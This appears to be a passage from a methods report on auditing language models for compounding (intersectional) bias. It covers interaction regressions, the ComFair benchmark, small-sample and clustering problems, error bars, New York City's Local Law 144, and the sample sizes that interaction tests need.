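Changing Emily Walsh to Lakisha Washington changes both the name and the race it signals. To separate the two effects, an auditor can replace Emily Walsh with another name that signals a white woman. The gap between those two versions shows how much the output changes when the name changes but the group does not. A gap between groups is evidence of a group effect only if it is larger than this within-group gap. Veldanda's experiment included neither within-group swaps nor repeats of identical prompts.

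Veldanda would have learned little from repeating prompts, because the models ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 a model nearly always produces the same text for the same prompt. Changing the name in a prompt can still change the text, as any other small edit can.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), an audit of hiring systems, includes swaps between names within the same group. It uses 100 first names for each of four groups (Black women, white women, Black men and white men), all with the surname Williams. It matches the names by how often they occur in a large collection of text, so that a rare name does not replace a common one.

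*Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses a weaker control, which keeps the name and changes the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The paper measures how many words two summaries of the same résumé share. Summaries written for different names shared slightly fewer words than summaries for the same name with different seeds. This shows that names affect the wording, but not that race or gender does, since summaries for two white women with different names might differ just as much.

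A third control is to reword the question without changing its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Most of the apparent effect of gender was therefore probably sensitivity to any edit. They recommend paraphrases that change as many tokens as the identity swap does, because larger edits change more answers.

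An experiment on medical triage with two Llama 3.1 models tested whether repeating prompts is a sufficient control. Of 24 edits to gender or writing style, 14 changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 had no more effect than a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the drop, but an auditor who only repeats prompts will probably overstate the effect of identity.

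Within-group swaps also let an auditor remove noise from the measured size of a gap. If random variation is independent of the true shift, the average squared gap equals the average squared shift plus the variance of the noise. In the example above, shifts of 0.3 and 0.6 give average squared gaps of 1.09 and 1.36. If within-group swaps have an average squared gap of 1, subtracting it leaves 0.09 and 0.36, whose square roots are 0.3 and 0.6. This recovers the doubling that was barely visible in the absolute gaps. The method works even if the model favours one group in some scenarios and the other group elsewhere, but the auditor still needs the four matched versions to calculate an interaction.

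### Being further away than either part

Comparing the sizes of gaps can also produce false findings of compounding. Several audits report intersectional bias for a combined group if it lies further from a reference group, or from the average, than either of its attributes does alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines this rule.

In their example, a model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to women than to men, and 4 more points of depression to Muslims than to Hindus. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman gets both increases. The distance between her scores and a Hindu man's, measured across the two scales together, is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. This exceeds both single-axis differences, so the rule flags compounding even though neither attribute changed the effect of the other.

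A test of how often the rule gives false alarms used 150 artificial datasets, built from real model answers by keeping the effect of each attribute and removing every interaction. Any pair of attributes the rule flagged was therefore a false alarm. With its usual significance test, the rule flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs per dataset, and at least one pair in every dataset.

The significance test is one reason additive effects are mistaken for compounding. Auditors often shuffle the identity labels at random among the cases and count a gap as significant if it exceeds most of the gaps in the shuffled data. But shuffling removes the single-axis effects as well as the interaction, so a combined group with two additive disadvantages will stand out from the shuffled data even without any compounding.

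The rule also misses real interactions. If being a woman raises a score and being Muslim lowers it, Muslim women will score near the average, and even a substantial interaction may leave them closer to it than women or Muslims as a whole. The rule is still a reasonable way to identify groups that get unusual treatment, which matters to the people in them, but it can't show why they get it.

### A regression with interaction terms

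The most direct way to test for an interaction is to include an interaction term in a regression. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset well suited to this, though the researchers did not use it that way. They worked at Anthropic and tested its Claude 2.0 model, which is now several generations old.

"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the good outcome. It then filled in each one with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100 in steps of ten), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five racial or ethnic groups (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American). This is called a factorial design, and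 it gives 9 × 3 × 5 × 70, or 9,450 prompts. Each pairing of race and gender has 630 prompts, so groups such as Black women are not underrepresented.

For each prompt, they recorded the probability that Claude would answer "yes" and converted it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 73% has log-odds of about 1. They then fitted this regression:

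log-odds of "yes" = baseline + age effect + gender effect + race effect + adjustments for the decision

The analysis uses a mixed-effects model with a 60-year-old white man as the baseline. The model adjusts the effects of age, gender and race for each decision, so gender could matter more for a loan than for a visa. But no term lets the effect of gender depend on race, or the effect of age depend on gender.

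Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were weaker when names signalled the identity. For an 80-year-old Black woman, the regression predicts bonuses for gender and race and a penalty for age. If Claude had penalized age more heavily in women than in men, the regression would have averaged the two penalties and applied the average to everyone. Tamkin and colleagues list the omission of intersectional effects among their limitations and suggest adding interaction terms in future work.

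For simplicity, take only white and Black men and women. Let W be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let B be 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. Let A be the person's age, measured from 60 in standard deviations of about 26 years. With the missing terms, the regression becomes

log-odds of "yes" = b₀ + b₁W + b₂B + b₃A + b₄WB + b₅WA + b₆BA + b₇WBA + adjustments for the decision

| Coefficient | Meaning |
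|---|---|
| b₀ | Log-odds of "yes" for a 60-year-old white man |
| b₁ | Gap between white women and white men at age 60 |
| b₂ | Gap between Black men and white men at age 60 |
| b₃ | Change for white men with every 26 years of age |
| b₄ | Race gap among women minus race gap among men, at age 60 |
| b₅ | Effect of age on white women minus its effect on white men |
| b₆ | Effect of age on Black men minus its effect on white men |
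| b₇ | Change in b₄ with every 26 years of age |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₀ is 1.0, b₁ is 0.3, b₂ is 0.5 and b₄ is −0.4. A 60-year-old white man has log-odds of 1.0, or a 73% chance of "yes". Adding the separate effects gives a Black woman of the same age log-odds of 1.8, or 86%. The interaction lowers this to 1.4, or 80%. Her chance is still higher than the white man's, but by less than the separate effects predict.

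Adding interactions to the regression also changes the meaning of b₁, from the gender effect averaged over all races and ages to the gender effect for white people aged 60. An auditor would then be wrong to report b₁ as the effect of being a woman in general.

The full dataset would need 22 interaction terms: eight for race and gender, two for age and gender, four for age and race, and eight for all three. With that many, some would look significant by chance, so the auditor should choose the important ones in advance or correct for multiple tests. The regression assumes that age has a linear effect. If a penalty only starts after 60, a term for each age group would describe it better. The interactions are measured on the log-odds scale, so they may differ from those measured in percentage points.

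An auditor can calculate the same interaction without a regression. For each of the 70 decisions, the auditor averages the log-odds over the nine ages, then subtracts the race gap among men from the race gap among women. The mean of those 70 differences is the average interaction, and their standard deviation divided by √70 is its standard error. Tamkin and colleagues found that simple averages gave nearly the same single-axis effects as their regression.

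### A later use of the same dataset

Yang and colleagues reused the 70 decisions with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but they did not add interactions either. They compared the 60-year-old white man's profile with the 14 profiles that differ from it in one attribute. The dataset has 135 profiles, so they left out the 120 that combine two or three differences.

On the larger model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, and changing the age to 100 lowered them by 0.72. But none of the 14 changes moved the output significantly more than a paraphrase of the same size did.

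The shifts may still have had a consistent direction, because the measures in this comparison, like absolute gaps, do not record direction. A paraphrase that raises the log-odds by 1 in half the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the other half would score the same as a change of race that raises them by 1 every time, though only the change of race would give one group an advantage. In a separate experiment on biographies of professors and nurses, Yang and colleagues used a signed regression and detected a gender effect. Changing a biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in Qwen3-32B, with almost no change in how often the model switched its answer. A good test of compounding should therefore include a harmless edit for comparison and record the direction of each shift.

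### Variants of the interaction test

Other audits include interactions. *STAR* (2024), in which people tried to provoke a model into producing harmful text, compares a regression that has only separate race and gender terms with one that also has race-gender interactions. Adding the interactions significantly improved the fit for hate speech (p = 0.004) and for stereotypes (p = 0.016). This comparison tests all the interactions together, so a significant result means that at least one race-gender combination departs from the additive prediction. The auditor needs further analysis to find out which one and in what direction.

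*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, uses a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in ratings into separate parts associated with race, gender and their interaction, plus a remainder. This analysis, too, gives one overall result for the interaction.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a separate difference of differences for each set of four groups. It reports five interactions in a Llama model, six in Qwen3-14B and one in Phi-4, and describes the interaction as "real but sparse and model-specific". Separate estimates show where the interactions are, but running more tests raises the chance of a false positive.

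Rahul and colleagues developed a method for testing hundreds of combinations at once. They wrote 10,000 short descriptions of fictional Indian people, varying their gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste. Thirteen open models of up to 24 billion parameters rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety, depression and other traits. The researchers then fitted a regression with a separate effect for every attribute and no interactions. A combined group's score is the distance between its average answers and those the regression predicts.

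They also replaced the shuffling test. For each person, they subtracted the answers predicted by the additive regression from the actual answers to get a remainder. They then flipped the sign of each person's remainder at random, added it back to the prediction, and recalculated every group's distance from the additive prediction, repeating this 2,000 times. This procedure preserves the single-axis effects, which are in the prediction, and removes any interaction, which is in the remainders. The 2,000 artificial datasets therefore show how far groups stray from the prediction when effects only add up.

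On the artificial data without interactions, this method flagged 0.09 pairs per dataset, compared with 66.1 for the older rule. When the researchers planted interactions of known size, it found 84% of them, while the older rule found 32% even with the improved significance test. When they rounded the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, the new method raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%, partly because rounding creates small interactions.

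With the models' real answers, the newer rule flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs, or 3.0%. The older rule flagged 52, only about nine of which the newer rule also flagged. In every model, combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation accounted for more flags than any other pair of axes. But the departures were small. A typical model gave queer transgender people 0.28 fewer points on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 than the separate effects predicted, and that difference weakened or vanished in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. Only about half of all flagged pairs were flagged again in a new sample of people.

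Rahul and colleagues then checked some interactions with sets of four descriptions that were identical except for two attributes. One set changed a man to a transgender person, a heterosexual person to a queer person, both, or neither. Another set combined two changes that they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class. It still showed a small interaction, which they used as a baseline for the others. The interaction between gender identity and orientation was about five times as large as this baseline. An interaction between caste and class was larger than the baseline in 12 of the 13 models, although the main analysis had missed it because too few descriptions had the relevant combination.

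### Adding an attribute to an existing test item

Many bias tests already cover one axis, and an auditor can extend them by inserting another attribute. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*. They built their benchmark, ComFair, by adding words for age, gender or race to items from four older sets of bias tests. It has 479,066 items, each linked to its original.

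The items cover four tasks. In recognition, a model classifies a sentence as biased or unbiased. In selection, it answers a question or picks the less biased option. The other two tasks are continuing a text and replying in a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored the responses to these two tasks for bias from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once on each item at temperature 0.

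One original selection item describes a man and a woman talking to a college counsellor. The woman is good at science and wants to major in mathematics, while the man wants to switch from computer science to film. The question is who wants to major in a scientific or technical subject. In the new version, both are described as Asian. A model that had correctly chosen the woman in the original item chose the man in the new one.

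Zhang and colleagues call new errors like this aggravation. Their aggravation rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. They call the opposite change masking, because a correct answer to the new item can hide a failure on the original. The masking rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct.

The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 original items right. Adding an attribute makes 10 of those wrong and corrects 10 of the other 30. Accuracy has not changed, yet the aggravation rate is 1% and the masking rate is 33%. In the selection task, adding "White" to gender items gave GPT-5-mini a masking rate of 100%, but the model had made very few errors on the original items.

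For recognition and selection, Zhang and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Recognition scores changed most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 on gender items was 0.471, rising to 0.641 with "Black" added and falling to 0.353 with "White" added. Adding "Black" made 34% of its originally correct answers wrong and 44% of its originally wrong ones correct. None of Qwen3-8B's answers on those items changed between correct and wrong. In selection, most models scored close to perfect and changed little on average.

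When ten models continued texts about gender stereotypes, adding "White" raised the bias score for all ten, while adding "Black" raised it for six and lowered it for four. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 about the direction of the change in 35 of 40 comparisons. Adding attributes also changed the models' ranking, so a developer who chose the fairest model on a single-axis test might have chosen a different one with the attributes added.

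### Why a change is not yet an interaction

Zhang and colleagues see their results as evidence that fairness is not simply the sum of separate attributes. But a model's output can change after the addition of an attribute even if the effects add up perfectly. Take an item about a woman. Adding "Black" changes the output by

output for a Black woman − output for a woman

If race has an effect of its own, this difference won't be zero. To find an interaction, the auditor has to make the same addition to a matching item about a man and subtract that change:

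(Black woman − woman) − (Black man − man)

As Rahul and colleagues point out, ComFair has no additive prediction of this kind to compare its results with.

Yes-or-no answers can make additive penalties look like compounding. In the cutoff example from the previous section, the penalties were additive, but the model refused the application worth 78 points only when both applied. HInter, a testing method that Rahul and colleagues also examined, would count this as a hidden failure, because changing two identity words alters the answer but changing either one alone does not.

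Some ComFair items come closer to measuring an interaction. When an item describes both a man and a woman, Zhang and colleagues add the same word, such as "Asian", to both. A general preference for or against Asian people could cancel out. If the model's answer switches from the woman to the man, gender might matter differently among Asian people, but the model might also handle any question about race differently, or the added word might have made the sentence more awkward. Accuracy scores can't separate these explanations.

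A further problem is that models respond differently to "a woman" and "a white woman". In the continuation task, adding "White" raised the bias score more than adding "Black" did in every model. It should have had little effect if models assumed that people were white unless told otherwise, so mentioning race at all seems to have an effect. It would therefore be better to compare the "Black" version with the "White" version, because both mention race, and see whether the difference depends on gender.

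Zhang and colleagues checked whether inserting any word would produce similar changes. In five models, they compared "Black" and "White" with "standing" in the selection task. On average, F1 rose by 0.102 with "Black" and by 0.025 with "White", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". F1 barely changed in the two Qwen models with any of the three words, so the average changes come mostly from the other three models.

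However, these figures can't come from the items behind the main selection results for gender and race. On those items, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.967 before anything was added, so it could rise by at most 0.033, but in the "standing" experiment it rose by 0.174 with "Black". The check supports the claim that race words can matter more than a neutral word on some items, but it doesn't validate the main results. Zhang and colleagues also ran each item only once, and some answers on borderline items would probably have changed after any edit. Those changes would raise both the aggravation and masking rates.

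ComFair is better evidence about the reliability of single-axis tests. If adding one word changes which model looks fairest, developers should be careful about relying on the original ranking, whether or not the attributes interact.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Question it can answer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Compare absolute gaps for combined groups with single-axis gaps | Do outputs differ more when people differ along several axes than along one? | Random variation can swamp additive compounding, and opposite effects can cancel |
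| Fit a regression with interaction terms to all combinations | Does the effect of one attribute depend on another, and in which direction? | It misses interactions that the auditor leaves out, and the answer depends on the scale |
| Add an attribute to an existing test item | Does a model's answer change when the prompt mentions another attribute? | It cannot separate an interaction from the added attribute's own effect |

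## Why samples of combined groups are small

To test for compounding, an auditor needs data on each combined group, and every added axis spreads the same data over more groups. Suppose an audit has 2,400 observations, divided evenly among two genders, five races, three age bands and four religions. Gender alone makes two groups of 1,200. Gender and race together make 10 groups of 240, adding age makes 30 groups of 80, and adding religion makes 120 groups of 20.

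Samples of real people are rarely so even. The following shares are invented but loosely resemble the United States.

| Axis | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| Gender | 50% women, 50% men |
| Race | 60% white, 19% Hispanic, 12% Black, 6% Asian, 3% other |
| Age | 40% under 40, 35% from 40 to 59, 25% 60 or over |
| Religion | 65% Christian, 28% none, 6% other, 1% Muslim |

If gender, race, age and religion were unrelated, a random sample of 2,400 people would include about 187 white Christian women under 40, but only three Muslim women aged 60 or over. The expected number of Black Muslim women aged 60 or over is 0.36, so about seven samples in ten would contain none. An auditor would need to sample about 133,000 people to expect 20 such women. Of the 120 groups, 28 would make up 80% of the sample, and 58 would each have an expected size below five. In reality, race, age and religion are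 related, so some groups would be larger than these estimates and others smaller.

Researchers often test fairness methods on the Adult Income dataset, which holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census database. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) set aside 30% of the records for testing. White people made up 86% of this test set, Native Americans 0.9%, and the oldest age group 0.1%. Many of the groups that combined a race with a ten-year age band contained only one person.

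### Records of people and synthetic prompts

An auditor who works from records cannot increase the number of people in them who have a rare combination of attributes. Moore could not add Black women to the pool of supervisors at Hughes Helicopters, and an employer that received three applications from older Muslim women last year can analyse only those three.

Prompts are different, because an auditor can write "a 70-year-old Muslim woman" as often as "a 30-year-old white man". Model output has also become cheap enough for very large samples. *Bias in the Tails*, the study of résumé summaries, covers 982,656 of them, divided equally among eight groups defined by race and gender, or 122,832 per group. But the summaries come from only 1,073 résumés, or about 916 summaries per résumé. The researchers varied the tasks listed under each job, the job advertisement, the name, the model and the random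 seed.

Plausible scenarios take far more effort to produce than model responses do. The researchers in one study started with about 3,000 synthetic career histories. They could match the jobs in 2,413 of these to American occupation codes, and 1,073 remained after they removed histories with fewer than two jobs or too little information about the work. They also had to check by hand that the job advertisements suited the applicants.

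Names are also scarce. The study used 320 first names that signal race and gender, 40 for each of the eight groups, from a list that earlier researchers had validated with voter registration and mortgage data. An auditor who also wants to signal age and religion would need names that people associate with, for example, an older Black Muslim woman, and would have to test that association. Otherwise, the auditor could state some of the attributes outright.

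Some combinations also make a scenario implausible. For example, Tamkin and colleagues' prompts include some about job offers to people aged 100. A model's response to such a prompt may be weak evidence of how it treats older applicants in practice.

Within these limits, the size of a combined group in a prompt-based audit is largely a design choice. Veldanda wrote 73 templates about single axes but only seven about combined groups, including one about credit. Each template compared two people, so the five models produced 800 explanations in total. Filling all 80 templates with four identities instead would have taken 1,600 explanations and produced 400 complete sets for measuring interactions. Some templates would have needed rewriting to suit all four identities, but the extra responses would have cost little.

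### Why repeated prompts are not independent evidence

Veldanda's 35 combined-group pairs are not independent, because the five pairs from each template, one per model, use the same scenario, decision and names. If a vaguely worded medical template leads one model to explain its decision differently to two patients, it may well do the same to the other four. The fifth pair then adds less information than a pair from a new template would.

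Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster (here, the five pairs from one template) and *r* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in gaps that lies between templates. When *r* is 0, pairs from the same template are no more alike than pairs from different templates, and when *r* is 1, all five models produce the same gap for a given template. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

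| *r* | Design effect | Effective number of pairs, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7 |

If *r* is 0.5, the 35 pairs carry as much information as about 12 independent ones. Testing ten models instead of five would raise this effective number only to about 13, and no number of models could raise it above 14. Doubling the number of templates, with the same five models, would raise it to 23.

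Pairs also cluster by model. Qwen3's explanations for the two people in a pair differed by 74.0 words on average, and Llama's by 12.6. Two pairs from Qwen3 are therefore more alike than two pairs from different models, and the design effect for templates doesn't account for this. The Mann-Whitney tests that Veldanda used treat all 35 pairs as independent. That usually makes p-values too small, so it can't explain the null result, but the result rests on less evidence than 35 independent pairs would provide.

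Sending the same prompt to one model many times has the same limit. Suppose the true gap has a variance of 50 across templates, and random variation in the model's responses adds another 50.

| Design | Requests for each version | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 templates, once each | 7 | 3.8 |
| 7 templates, ten times each | 70 | 2.8 |
| 7 templates, without limit | unlimited | 2.7 |
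| 70 templates, once each | 70 | 1.2 |

Repetition averages out the randomness in the responses, but it can't show what would have happened in other scenarios.

### How large the correlation is in practice

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured *r* for two benchmarks unrelated to bias. One consists of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. For a small model, *r* was 0.74 on this benchmark, meaning that about three quarters of the variation in the model's success rate lay between templates.

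Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the problems came from ten templates, with ten versions of each. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score 51% of the time.

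The other benchmark has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project had little in common, with a median *r* of 0.034 across 129 AI systems. With an *r* that low, Veldanda's 35 pairs would provide as much information as about 31 independent pairs.

In an audit, the relevant *r* is the correlation between gaps within a template. Gaps may be less correlated than the scores themselves, because subtracting one version's score from the other's removes whatever makes a scenario easy or hard for both people. An auditor can only check whether they are by estimating *r* from the audit's own data.

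### Error bars for clustered and small samples

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the usual starting point for such estimates, recommends clustered standard errors. For every pair of observations in the same cluster, the method multiplies their differences from the overall average. If both observations are above the average or both are below it, the product is positive and increases the standard error. If observations in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out and the standard error stays about the same.

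In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. In another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%.

Miller also recommends averaging repeated answers to each question before calculating a standard error, and advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model may always get a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that remains between questions after averaging. Veldanda used temperature 0, which made the responses repeatable but may have exaggerated the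 differences between templates in the same way.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested common error bars on simulated data. Most, including Miller's, rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues accept relying on the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but in small samples the intervals were too narrow, even with clustering. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried.

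If a model advances all 20 applicants in a group, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to advance every future applicant from that group. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead for independent yes-or-no results, runs from 84% to 100%. They also warn against relying on a benchmark's total size when its parts are small. By the same reasoning, 2,400 observations split into 120 groups of 20 do not justify large-sample error bars for each group.

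When an audit has few templates, the auditor can estimate *r* from other data. Qiu compared two ways of correcting the intervals for the mathematics problems. Resampling whole templates from the test itself raised coverage from 51% to 85% when there were ten templates. Widening the intervals with an *r* estimated from separate problems brought coverage close to the intended 95%. Veldanda's 73 single-axis templates could have been used to estimate *r* for the seven combined-group templates, if both kinds had a similar *r*.

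Statisticians already use these methods, but software for applying them to language models is new. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons, and says that a standard, tested implementation had been missing.

### The largest gap among many small groups

Small samples can hide real compounding or produce large gaps between groups that don't actually differ. Suppose every group in the 2,400 observations has a true average score of 70, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. An auditor calculates each group's average and reports the gap between the highest and the lowest.

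| Axes | Groups | People per group | Typical gap between highest and lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1,200 | 0.3 points |
| Gender and race | 10 | 240 | 2.0 points |
| Gender, race and age | 30 | 80 | 4.6 points |
| Gender, race, age and religion | 120 | 20 | 11.5 points |

All of these gaps are noise. They grow partly because averages vary more in smaller groups, and partly because the highest and lowest averages tend to be further apart when there are more groups. An auditor who compared the 0.3-point gap for gender with the 11.5-point gap for the full combination might report severe compounding.

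Testing the lowest group on its own would not reveal the mistake, because the test assumes that the auditor chose the group in advance, not for having the lowest score. Among 120 groups of 20, the lowest average is typically about 5.7 points below the true one. That is 2.6 standard errors, which would give a p-value of about 0.01 under the test's assumption.

Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. The average for a group of three has a standard error of 5.8 points, compared with 0.7 for a group of 187, so the smallest groups tend to appear at both the top and bottom of any ranking. In the invented population, older Muslim women could easily have the lowest average in one sample and the highest in the next.

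Lum and colleagues show that this upward bias affects all six measures of disparity they examined, including the gap or ratio between the highest and lowest groups and the average distance from the mean. To correct for it, they propose calculating the variance of the group averages and subtracting the variance that sampling noise would produce. In the example with 120 groups, noise alone gives the averages a variance of about 100 ÷ 20, or 5. Subtracting 5 leaves roughly zero, which is correct.

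The corrected measure still needs error bars, which are often computed with the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws random samples from the existing data. Each redraw adds noise to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second amount. They tested this in simulations with 100 groups of 50 people and a classifier that was 80% accurate for every group. With the second correction, 99.7% of intervals included the true variance of zero, compared with none of 1,000 without it.

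The correction also changed a result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Uncorrected intervals suggested that the classifier's success in identifying high earners differed by race and by age. After the correction, the data were also compatible with no difference.

A corrected variance measures disparity across all groups but doesn't identify the group that fares worst. Auditors could avoid some of the noise by dropping small groups, as New York City's rules for hiring software allow, but Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalize already marginalized people.

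### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers may not use such software in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains the requirements in a set of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An audit must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but it does not have to cover age or religion. For each category, the auditor calculates the share of applicants selected, or the share who score above the median if the tool gives scores. The impact ratio is this share divided by the highest share in any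 category. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, an option the agency added after a public consultation. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) applies this option to the impact ratio, while the questions and answers refer more loosely to the "required calculations". Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, note that the option is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

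The exemption is statistically justified because the impact ratio uses the highest rate in the data, which makes it sensitive to noise. If a tool selected half of every group in the long run, ten groups of 100 applicants would typically have selection rates from about 42% to 58%. The lowest impact ratio would be about 0.73, below the warning level, even though the tool treated all groups alike.

A group's share of the applicants is a poor measure of whether it is too small to analyse. With a 2% cutoff, an auditor could leave a group of 19,000 out of an audit of a million applicants, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be less than half a percentage point. The same cutoff would require the auditor to include a group of five in an audit of 200 applicants.

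The exemption also affects combined groups most. In the invented population, people of "other" race make up 3% of applicants, so the auditor must report their impact ratio. If they are split evenly by sex, each group makes up 1.5% of applicants, and the auditor may omit both. Any racial group below 4% can be missing from the combined results but still appear in the results by race.

Under the rules, employers with small samples can also combine their data with those of other employers that use the same tool. If there are still too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, which could include fictional applicants in equal numbers from every group. NYC DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, except that the summary must explain where the data came from. Auditors may not fill gaps in the records by inferring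 applicants' race or sex.

The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of Local Law 144's enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the Comptroller's figures. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same companies. The city agency had received two complaints in two years, and only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place.

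The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026, it had a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to take stock of their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement may lead more employers to publish audits, but under the current rules those audits can still omit the smallest combined groups.

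## How much data a test of compounding needs

A test of compounding can use thousands of observations and still have low statistical power, because it estimates an interaction. An interaction is the difference between two gaps, and each gap has its own sampling error.

### From two averages to four

Suppose an auditor has *N* independent scores, divided equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The scores within each group have a standard deviation of *s*. An average of *n* scores has a variance of *s*²/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two averages is the sum of their variances.

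The gender effect is the women's average minus the men's, with N/2 scores in each:

variance = s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N, so the standard error is 2s/√N

The interaction uses all four group averages, with N/4 scores in each:

variance = 4 × s²/(N/4) = 16s²/N, so the standard error is 4s/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so an auditor needs four times as many scores to detect an interaction as reliably as a gender effect of the same size. If the interaction is only half as large as the gender effect, the auditor needs 16 times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

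Gelman's example shows how an auditor who ignores the rule can miss an interaction. A test has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Significance requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the additional 0.84 means that four in five estimates will reach that threshold. An interaction half the size of the gender effect, estimated with twice the standard error, is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. An audit with an 80% chance of detecting the gender effect therefore has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction.

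A third axis doubles the standard error again. The three-way interaction uses eight averages of N/8 scores each, so its variance is 8 × s²/(N/8), or 64s²/N, and its standard error is 8s/√N. The table gives the number of scores needed for 80% power when *s* is 10 points.

| Effect | True size | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single axis | 2 points | 784 |
| Interaction of two axes | 2 points | 3,136 |
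| Interaction of two axes | 1 point | 12,544 |
| Interaction of three axes | 1 point | 50,176 |
| Interaction of three axes | 0.5 points | 200,704 |

Medical researchers also need large samples to detect an interaction between two treatments tested in one trial. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives an example in which a trial needs 2,656 patients to detect an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

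Regression output can make an interaction seem to need less data than it does. If the auditor codes each attribute as 0 or 1, the coefficient for women applies only to white women, so it is estimated from half the data. In Gelman's simulation with 1,000 observations, this coding raised the standard error of each single-axis coefficient from 0.63 to 0.89, while the standard error of the interaction stayed at 1.26. An auditor who compared 1.26 with 0.89 would think that the interaction needed only twice the data.

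### How large an interaction to expect

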